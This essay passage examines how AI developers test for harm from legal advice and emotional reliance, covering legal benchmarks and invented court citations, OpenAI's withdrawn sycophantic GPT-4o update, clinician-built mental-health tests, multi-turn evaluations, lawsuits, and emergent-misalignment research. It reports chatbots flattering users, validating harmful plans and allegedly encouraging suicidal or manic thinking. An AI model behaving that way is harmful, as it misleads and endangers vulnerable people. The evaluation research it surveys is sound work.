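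It is also unclear how often the grader would agree with a lawyer. When OpenAI checked its grader for GPT-5, people agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. That is plausible for names and dates, which anyone can look up, but deciding whether a rule applies to someone's situation often takes legal training.

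OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, to see whether it made the same mistakes. It made them much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of test depends on users noticing the error. A tenant who misses a court date because of a chatbot's mistake may eventually find out, but someone who gives up a good claim on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was wrong.

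The evidence for Astra's skill at professional legal work is less formal. On its launch page, OpenAI quotes Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey, who found Astra a significant improvement on complex legal tasks and compared its approach to that of "a discerning lawyer". Grupen's team can presumably judge legal work well, but the statement includes no scores and concerns work for lawyers, who can check the results.

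### Tests of legal skill

Academics began testing models' legal skill well before these system cards. For LegalBench, released in 2023, 40 contributors produced 162 tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. Most of the tasks have short answers that a program can grade. They test whether a model can do one step of a lawyer's reasoning, but they don't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do.

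In *There is no free benchmark*, a Stanford University paper published in July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that existing legal benchmarks often reuse old datasets that don't resemble real legal work, or focus narrowly on reasoning. They give LegalBench, which one of them helped lead, as an example of the second problem.

In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a legal test specifically for safety. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Peking University, collected 24,860 multiple-choice questions and 1,106 open ones, mainly from legal sources in mainland China and Hong Kong. They sorted the questions into four levels of risk. The highest covers dangers such as domestic violence and threats to public safety, the second housing and consumer rights, and the third matters such as privacy and employment. The lowest includes animal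 welfare.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 80.5%, and the average for all 20 models was 68.8%. These models are now old, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones. Faulty questions may also have lowered the scores. Cao and colleagues used AI models to turn legal materials into questions, and 89.8% of the sample they checked by hand were correct. If about 10% of all the questions were faulty, they could account for up to half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent mistakes.

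The open questions produced a noticeably different ranking:

| Model | Multiple-choice score | Rank on multiple choice | Rank on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5% | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.6% | 5 | 2 |

Knowing the right option and writing a good answer may be somewhat different skills, in law as in medicine. But the multiple-choice scores differ only slightly, and GPT-4o judged the open answers by choosing the better of two. Its choices matched human judgements 82.2% of the time, and it doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers much, since it came fourth.

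*SafeLawBench* mostly tests legal knowledge about subjects where safety matters. Its risk levels describe the subject of a question rather than the harm a wrong answer would do. A question about domestic violence could be about an obscure definition, while the answer to one about consumer rights could determine whether someone loses their savings. The multiple-choice score measures only accuracy and counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refused every question would score zero, although it would get full marks on OpenAI's test for regulated advice.

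More recent benchmarks come closer to what lawyers do. *PLawBench* (January 2026) has three kinds of task: advising members of the public, analysing cases, and drafting legal documents. In the first, a model has to identify the legal issue and clarify the key facts, which is what a worried tenant needs. The rubrics cover risk, procedure and professional ethics as well as legal knowledge. Of these benchmarks, *PLawBench* seems the most relevant to reliance harm, although it measures the quality of the answer and not what the client does with it.

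*LexRubric* (2026), from June, also uses rubrics for open-ended legal tasks, and cites PRBench, an earlier collection of expert-written rubrics for professional work in law and finance. A language model does the grading, and *LexRubric* compares its judgements with those of experts. It reports both simple agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

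Correcting for chance agreement can make a big difference. Suppose that the experts and the model each mark 80% of criteria as met. They would agree 68% of the time even if each marked criteria at random at that rate. Agreement of 82% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a judge picks the better of two answers, as in *SafeLawBench*, chance agreement is only about 50%, so the same 82% gives a kappa of 0.64. Graders for different legal benchmarks can therefore have the same agreement rate but differ considerably in quality.

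### Errors in commercial research tools

Lawyers are more likely to use specialised research tools than a general chatbot. These tools search legal databases before answering, which should make invented cases less common. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of them on more than 200 questions. Guha and colleagues recount that one of the tools, made by Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% of the questions, although the company had promoted it as avoiding hallucinations. Thomson Reuters then published its own error rate for the first time, reporting 10%.

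Sample size can't explain the difference between 10% and 33%, because with 200 questions the 95% interval around 33% runs from roughly 27% to 40%. The two sides must have used different questions or counted different things as errors. Magesh and colleagues published their method, but Thomson Reuters gave too little detail about its own to determine which figure better describes ordinary use. Many of the questions lawyers ask are probably easier than the ones the researchers chose, so 10% could be accurate for a typical day's work and 33% for difficult questions.

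Another company made a test look harder than it was. Paxton AI announced that its tool had scored more than 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha and colleagues report that the task was to tell whether one case had explicitly overruled another, and that a simple program that looks only at which words appear gets nearly all the answers right. The score therefore shows very little about how often the tool would mislead a lawyer.

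The 33% figure describes a product from more than two years ago and shouldn't be quoted as the current rate. GPT-5.2's rate of under 1% is much newer, but OpenAI counted individual claims, while Magesh and colleagues counted answers with an error. General models have probably improved a great deal at legal research since 2024, but we can't tell by how much from these two numbers. A better comparison would involve asking current tools the same questions and having lawyers grade every answer.

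### Invented citations in court

Court records provide direct evidence of harm from relying on AI models. A lawyer, or someone representing themselves, asks a model for cases that support an argument, and the model invents one. The user cites it in a court filing, and the judge or the other side discovers that the case doesn't exist. Chief Justice John Roberts drew attention to the problem in his 2023 report on the US federal courts.

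Guha and colleagues cite more than 120 documented cases involving invented citations or law. They submitted their paper in May 2025, so the figure was out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026 and is best treated as a minimum.

A count like this can't show how often the problem happens, because it doesn't include how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations nobody caught. The count could rise because models are getting worse, but it could also rise while they improve rapidly, if more people use them or judges start checking citations.

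Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because anyone with a legal database can search for them. Guha and colleagues describe subtler failures, in which a tool misreads an argument or cites a real case for something it doesn't support. Many people who rely on legal advice also never go to court, so no judge will see the error if a chatbot wrongly tells an employee that they aren't entitled to overtime pay.

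Even so, these cases show that legal errors happen in practice. Some of the people who filed invented citations were lawyers, so professional training isn't always enough protection. A member of the public is even less likely to know how to check a case.

### The argument for public benchmarks

Guha and colleagues argue that law needs public benchmarks comparable to those in medicine and software. They call the legal AI market "illegible", meaning there is little public information about how well its products work. Few outsiders know how often a particular tool invents a case, or whether it does better on criminal procedure than on securities law. Law firms therefore can't easily choose between products, law schools don't know what to teach about them, and developers can't learn from one another's failures.

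Courts have the same problem when they write rules about AI. Many have told lawyers to disclose any use of AI, whether for a harmless summary or an unchecked legal argument. Guha and colleagues suggest that better information about each kind of tool would allow more precise rules. This seems right, although some judges might prefer a simple rule even with good data.

Some of the paper's description is out of date. It reports that, apart from work on finding documents for lawsuits, no public benchmarks exist for answering legal research questions, drafting briefs or editing contracts. The journal accepted the paper in October 2025, before *PLawBench* and *LexRubric* appeared. Both weaken the claim that nobody is building realistic legal tests. But neither tests the major commercial products on the questions their customers ask, so the complaint about products remains strong.

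Legal tasks make up about 0.3% of the tasks in benchmarks for AI agents. This fits the complaint that evaluations favour the fields developers know best, but it isn't the best evidence for it. Even with thousands more legal tasks, AI's performance in law could still be hard to judge if the tasks were all exam questions, or if the companies that sell legal tools kept their results private.

### What makes legal tests difficult

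Guha and colleagues think law is harder to test than most fields, partly because the right answer depends so much on place. An X-ray that shows pneumonia in California also shows it in Alabama, but eviction rules can vary between counties and change from year to year. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so even 50 questions for each would make over 150,000, all of which lawyers would have to check regularly.

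A benchmark could test eviction law without covering every county. A sample of 200 questions spread over 40 counties would show roughly how often a model gets eviction rules wrong, though not where the errors are worst. It could also test whether the model asks where the tenant lives before answering. This may be the most useful behaviour to check, and a grader could do so without knowing any local law.

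Lawyers also disagree about what makes legal work good. They have no accepted measure of a good contract, and a brief that persuades one judge may fail with another. A benchmark therefore needs several graders, which raises its cost. But OpenAI built HealthBench even though doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in the company's check of it. Some legal questions also have clear answers, such as how long a tenant has to respond or whether a cited case exists.

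Even legal citations can be expensive to check. Court decisions are public in principle, but a few companies control the only comprehensive collections in the United States. A university checking thousands of citations may therefore have to pay one of the companies whose products it is testing. Client documents are even harder to get, because lawyers have to keep them confidential. Researchers could instead ask lawyers to invent realistic cases, as doctors do for medical tests, but the clients in invented cases tend to be more organised than real ones.

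Cost is probably the most serious obstacle, because a free-form legal answer usually needs a trained reader to grade it. Guha and colleagues note that this limits how many products researchers can test and how often. Universities also have little reason to repeat a test, because journals reward the first benchmark in a field much more than later updates. If universities publish the questions, developers may train on them, which would make later scores less reliable.

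These problems make law harder to test, but they don't fully explain why it has had so much less attention than medicine, which is just as unfamiliar to most AI engineers and also needs expert graders. One difference is that doctors already had a strong tradition of measuring results, whereas lawyers have tended to measure effort, such as hours worked. OpenAI could therefore find many doctors who were used to the idea of scoring treatment. It also had health products to sell. Familiarity may still matter here, but through lawyers' unfamiliarity with testing.

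### Who should do the testing

A general-purpose developer has some reason to leave the testing of legal advice to legal software companies and lawyers. Harvey, a legal software company, knows much more about legal work than most AI engineers do, and a law firm can try a product on its own documents. Lawyers also have a professional duty to be competent and to understand the risks of their tools. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing is responsible for it, whichever company made the model.

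Guha and colleagues doubt that software companies or law firms will produce reliable public results. Software companies want to sell their products, and they can choose tasks the products do well on, report an average that hides the weak areas, or not publish a bad score. Customer confidentiality can also prevent these companies from seeing how people use their products. A law firm that discovers which tool is best has an advantage over its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep its results secret. Law firms could pool their money for shared tests, but the largest firms would probably decide what to test, and they do little work on evictions.

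Regulation currently adds to the problem because most of the new rules apply to lawyers who use AI, not to the products. A lawyer may therefore be required to understand a tool even though its maker is not required to explain it.

Independent testers have weaknesses too. Academics often can't access tools that companies sell only to law firms, and state regulators rarely have the technical staff. Guha and colleagues therefore suggest three arrangements, depending on the budget. With enough money, a public body could run regular tests on secret questions, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for face recognition. If there is less money, software companies, law firms, universities and regulators could share the work. If there is very little, they say funders should pay for small tests of the tools that people without lawyers use, in areas such as bankruptcy, housing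 and child custody.

That last suggestion is also the best answer to the claim that testing is someone else's job. A person who asks ChatGPT about an eviction isn't a customer of a legal software company and has no lawyer to check the answer. Guha and colleagues point out that there is still no reliable information on whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give these people accurate advice. They focus on legal software companies, law firms, academics and public bodies, and say little about what general-purpose developers could do themselves. Yet OpenAI already picks out legal questions from prompts that resemble real conversations, and housing lawyers could grade the answers.

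## Emotional reliance and flattery

People also ask chatbots about grief, loneliness and quarrels with their partners, and a model can harm them even when its facts are all correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had known about such flattery for at least two years but had no test for it that could stop a launch. It has since built several with the help of clinicians.

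### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the failure. OpenAI shapes its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their weights affect how the model behaves.

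The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job to sell a doubtful invention, and the model could give either of two answers:

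| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 90% and 10% | Total, weighted 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Praises the idea | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The candid answer wins with the first set of weights and the flattering one wins with the second, although neither answer has changed.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. But A/B tests relied on things like thumbs-up ratings, so this one partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to get, and a flattering model should do well on it.

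The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

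The only warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

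The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) reported that people were soon posting examples of the model praising dubious and harmful ideas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model's personality had become too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. These behaviours could do much more damage than excessive praise.

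### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI named sycophancy in its GPT-4 system card in March 2023 and warned in a footnote that it "can worsen with scale". The card also listed overreliance among the risks the company had explored. OpenAI was therefore already aware of these risks in 2025, but there was a gap in its testing for them.

Emotional reliance had a similar history. In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these cases seemed harmless but needed longer study. It also suggested that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence.

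The same card describes a much more thorough study of another social risk, the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and checked a week later whether their opinions had lasted. Persuasion was then one of the four risks in OpenAI's safety framework, and a high enough score would have delayed the release. This shows that OpenAI could organise a large study of how a model affects people when its own rules called for one.

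OpenAI had also studied emotional effects directly, in a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab on the psychosocial effects of chatbots. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum from the week of the withdrawal, links to the trial and quotes the company's first explanation of the failure, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Another developer, Anthropic, began evaluating its Claude models for sycophancy in 2022, before it released any of them to the public. AI researchers also know sycophancy well, because it can result from how they train models. If developers simply tested what they knew best, OpenAI should have had a launch test for sycophancy long before 2025.

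OpenAI seems to have been less familiar with how people were using its product. It acknowledged that it hadn't fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The familiarity claim is more believable in this form than as a claim that OpenAI was generally ignorant of psychology.

### Tests written with clinicians

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems with a model's personality or reliability, even when its metrics were good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a larger effort, in which more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the models' responses or advised on the approach.

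OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in three areas and had outside experts review them. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that damages someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company used the guides to train and test the model.

| Area | Users showing signs each week | August GPT-5, automatic score | October GPT-5, automatic score | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
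|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

These shares of users are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 people a week could be showing signs of psychosis or mania. On the same basis, about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same number showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Some people would be in more than one group.

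The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.16% of users, and only about a third of those would be real cases. OpenAI warns about this problem and expects its figures to change as its methods improve.

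The automatic grader's scores showed much larger improvements than the clinicians' ratings. Undesired responses, as scored by the automatic grader, fell by about 90% for psychosis and mania, 60% for suicide and self-harm, and 95% for emotional reliance. The clinicians' figures were between 39% and 52%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August GPT-5 in these situations. The clinicians and the automatic grader may have assessed different kinds of conversation. But the automatic grader checked answers against the same guides OpenAI had used to train the model, so the clinicians' lower figures probably better reflect how much the answers improved.

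The clinicians often disagreed with one another too. Any two of them agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Assuming they would agree on half of the responses by chance, this gives a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. Doctors grading HealthBench answers agreed at about the same rate, so mental health may not be much harder to grade than the rest of medicine. Still, this much disagreement makes it hard to tell whether a new model is slightly better or slightly worse than the last.

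OpenAI also estimated that undesired responses in real conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. It didn't publish the actual rates, so outsiders can't tell how many undesired responses remained. The company added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that it built the new test sets around cases its existing models handled badly, which partly accounts for the low August scores.

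### A release with slightly worse scores

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) on 12 November, just over two weeks after announcing the new tests. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational, even though the model did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance.

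The decision is easier to defend than the one in April because the new model still did better than the August version on both tests, and OpenAI published the regressions. OpenAI also measured how often undesired responses occurred when a small number of real users tried the model. These measurements suggested a slight improvement for mental health and another regression for emotional reliance. Both results had low statistical confidence, because bad responses are rare and the trial was small.

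The other new model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, also did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test for emotional reliance, but it did better in live use, and this time confidence in the live result was high. OpenAI's fixed tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad responses from older models, so they are closer to a worst case. Live measurements show what happens to ordinary users but can miss rare disasters.

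OpenAI now had measures for both emotional reliance and cybersecurity risk, but it didn't publish an emotional reliance score below which it would have held back either GPT-5.1 model. In the same document, it judged that the models had no plausible chance of reaching its published "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

### Problems that build up over a conversation

A single reply may seem kind and reasonable yet contribute to a harmful pattern. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask whether a door handle is contaminated, receive reassurance, feel better, and then ask about the next handle. Weeks of reassurance could strengthen the compulsion, even though a clinician who saw only one reply might not object to it.

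Anthropic's results from late 2025 show how much a test of single messages can miss. The percentages are the shares of cases in which each model responded appropriately:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a troubled conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

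On single messages, the older Opus 4.1 looks almost as safe as its successors, but in longer conversations it responded appropriately just over half the time. For the hardest test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback and had the new model continue them from the middle. Changing direction at that point is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said.

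The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Yet the three did better on sycophancy than any other leading model Anthropic tested with Petri, its tool in which one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. The low percentages may exaggerate the problem, because Anthropic didn't select conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, and some may not have needed correcting. But publishing only the Petri comparison would have given a very different impression of the same models.

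By September 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes extended conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which the simulated user reacts to what the model says. OpenAI grades every response in these conversations, but only the final response in its standard tests. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI also has a stricter standard for emotional reliance among teenagers, and trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

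OpenAI reports the share of messages in these tests that are safe. This can make long conversations look safer than they are, just as an error rate per claim can make a long legal answer look more reliable than it is. Even if 98% of messages are safe, roughly a third of 20-message conversations could contain an unsafe one. The share of conversations that go wrong is a better measure of the risk to a vulnerable person.

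Anthropic's current tests seem to put less emphasis on emotional reliance. The table of contents of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists mental health evaluations for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but no separate one for emotional reliance. Anthropic's broader audit of the models' behaviour may partly cover it.

Outside readers have also criticised how companies present weak results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises one such review. Anthropic reported in the card that its models had become worse at some conversations about suicide, and the reviewers objected that it had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the pattern extended across the leading developers.

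### An independent test of nine models

The most detailed independent test of these longer conversations is *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026). They created 30 imaginary users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. An AI model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations. Another model graded the replies on 13 kinds of risk that three psychiatrists had selected.

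Concerning behaviour generally increased as the conversations continued, and it rose fastest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. It also depended on the combination of a user's vulnerability and their request, which a test that gave every user the same personality would not detect. For example, users with obsessive-compulsive disorder got fairly safe responses overall, but not when they wanted emotional closeness or help with a risky plan.

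Newer models were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average and Grok 4 the worst. The researchers ran the conversations with Anthropic's Petri. Anthropic uses this kind of tool to evaluate its own models, so Claude may have had an advantage. All nine chatbots are now old, so the ranking no longer helps in choosing one.

Automatic grading appears to have worked well. Scores from two grading models had a correlation of 0.9, and the University of Oxford reports substantial agreement between the automatic assessments and those of clinicians who judged the same interactions. It also reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one concerning response early in a conversation and later exchanges became safer. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some of the harm by catching the first bad reply.

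The study deliberately put the chatbots under pressure, so it can't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use. Its conversations also lasted at most ten turns, while someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may talk to it every evening for months. Because the users were simulated, the study couldn't show whether people neglect their friends as they become dependent. Measuring that kind of harm requires following real people over time, as OpenAI and MIT's trial began to do.

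### Disagreement about good answers

Even with perfect records of every conversation, experts would disagree about some of the answers. Platformer points out that there is little consensus on what a chatbot should do when someone expresses thoughts of self-harm or delusions. Giving them a crisis line number seems better than nothing, but they can easily ignore it. Some people may also take a quick referral as a sign that the chatbot doesn't want to talk to them.

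Reducing one harm can increase another. Weilnhammer and colleagues found such trade-offs among the risks they measured, and Anthropic found one between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which probably explains why that model corrected course most often. In testing, the pushback could feel excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5, which then did worst. Neither setting is obviously right for everyone, since a person planning to stop their medication may need more pushback than someone whose mother has just died.

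A company's commercial interests can make this choice harder. The Decoder describes OpenAI's work with clinicians as a shift from its earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like. Users who feel attached to a chatbot are likely to use it more, so behaviour that worries clinicians may improve the figures product managers track. In this case, commercial success was a reason to trust the wrong test, whereas the usual commercial explanation is that companies test more where they have something to sell.

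### Lawsuits and inquiries

Public embarrassment over the GPT-4o update is a more likely cause of OpenAI's first launch tests for sycophancy than lawsuits are. The company promised the tests on 2 May 2025, almost four months before the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that catalogues corporate misconduct, dates that lawsuit to 26 August.

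The lawsuit may have sped up the later work on mental health. A week after the parents sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduce parental controls within a month. The new tests for emotional reliance followed in October. But OpenAI said that this work had already begun, and reported that GPT-5, launched in August before the lawsuit, had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. It also said it still needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

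According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case involving a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Both sides could be partly right about what the chatbot wrote, because a model may recommend a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in another.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI's account confirms only that some testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, which was a separate decision.

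More cases came in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Carroll's (2026) *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

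Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona and Nebraska, also announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes the suits as challenging how ChatGPT earns users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children, and suggests that the outcome could affect how companies test future models. These suits came too late to have caused the tests OpenAI reported for Astra in September.

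These are allegations from complaints, which give only the plaintiff's side. Causation will also be hard to establish. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using ChatGPT, some will die however well it responds, and a good response may save others. A court can examine what the chatbot wrote to one person, but finding out whether it raises or lowers the risk across all these people would take data, most of which only OpenAI has.

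### Whether expertise was missing

In April 2025, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, and it had used outside testers with healthcare backgrounds since GPT-4. But the people who did the hands-on checks of the update were, in its words, "experienced model designers". A psychiatrist might have recognised sooner that agreeing with a manic user is dangerous, and would have had a stronger reason to object than a feeling that something was off.

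OpenAI to some extent overruled the testers' doubts by launching the update despite knowing about them. However, the testers hadn't clearly identified the problem, so the company wasn't rejecting an explicit warning about sycophancy. The more important weakness was that nobody had turned the concern into a measurement. OpenAI's process gave more weight to the numbers supporting a launch than to the testers' impressions.

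GPT-5.1 shows that measurement isn't always enough either. By then OpenAI had tests that clinicians had helped design, and the tests detected a slight decline, but OpenAI had published no rule for how large a decline would stop a release. It could set such a rule in advance, for example by deciding not to release a chat model that does worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in both fixed tests and live use. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse in both, but the live result was so uncertain that a rule requiring strong statistical evidence would probably have allowed its release.

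## Whether safety results in software carry over to other fields

A developer could defend testing mostly on software by arguing that honesty and caution are general traits of a model. If they are, the model should show them whether it is repairing a database or answering a tenant's question, so the developer may as well test it where tasks are plentiful and easy to grade. This is the best defence of concentrated testing, and researchers can check its premise by running the same kind of test in several fields.

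### What would have to be true

A weak version of the argument requires only that models rank in the same order of safety across fields. If the more careful of two models in software is also the more careful one in medicine, a hospital could use software tests to choose between them. A change of order between fields would refute this version. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a stronger version, in which failure rates are similar across fields. A large difference in one model's failure rates between fields would refute that version, even if the order never changed.

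For software safety results to carry over to other fields, the tests must also measure conduct rather than knowledge. A model may avoid a risky command because its training data included thousands of accounts of deleted databases, yet miss an equally serious risk in a custody dispute. Even an honest model can still give a tenant the wrong deadline. Honest mistakes like this cause much of the harm to people who rely on models in law and medicine. The argument that results carry over applies, at most, to harms from a model's conduct, such as deception, recklessness and flattery.

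### Training that spreads between fields

The best evidence for general traits comes from experiments that deliberately make a model worse. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues retrained models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then behaved toxically on general prompts. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The models therefore seem to have learned something about intent, not just a habit of writing bad code.

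The effect doesn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 generated questions per field paired with correct or incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any one field made a model misbehave broadly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. All the advice fields had a similar effect, larger than insecure code's, though the paper attributes this to how the data was generated.

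These results make it hard to argue that a model's conduct in each field is entirely separate. But training on thousands of consistently bad answers affects a model far more than ordinary training flaws do. A model damaged this way would probably fail tests in any field, so software tests would catch it. A model with a narrower fault could still pass in software and fail elsewhere. The experiments also give no reason to prefer testing in software, since training on bad legal advice harmed conduct in other fields at least as much as training on bad code did.

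This kind of spread is hard to measure cleanly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a check that excludes every test question whose subject appeared in the training data. The training data covered so many subjects that only 23 of 400 questions on made-up facts and 71 of 400 on sycophancy remained. With 23 questions, a measured rate of around 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

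### One decision in five fields

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested caution more directly by having a model decide whether to launch an AI system immediately or look at evidence about its safety first. In healthcare, the model plays a clinical director launching an emergency triage assistant, and in cybersecurity, a security lead launching a patching system. The other systems detect fraud, moderate content and screen possible drugs. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing.

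Tafveez combined the five fields with every level of four other factors:

5 fields × 3 probabilities of a problem × 4 levels of severity × 5 costs of looking × 3 ways of presenting the evidence = 900 scenarios

Each model faced each scenario five times. The table shows how often the models chose to look when the scenario offered a named report:

| Model | Overall | When past problems were negligible | When past problems were severe |
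|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Nearly 100% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% |

The field mattered less than severity. Each model's rate differed by 10 to 16 points between the fields where it was most and least careful. That is more than chance would usually produce with 300 decisions per field. It is about as large as the effect of raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70%, which was at most 21 points.

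These results support the weak version of the argument fairly well. Opus 4.8 looked most often and o3 least often in all five fields. GPT-5.5 looked more often than Sonnet 4.6 in healthcare and content moderation, but less often in the other three. Someone who tested these two only in cybersecurity would therefore have picked the less careful one for a hospital, although they were close overall.

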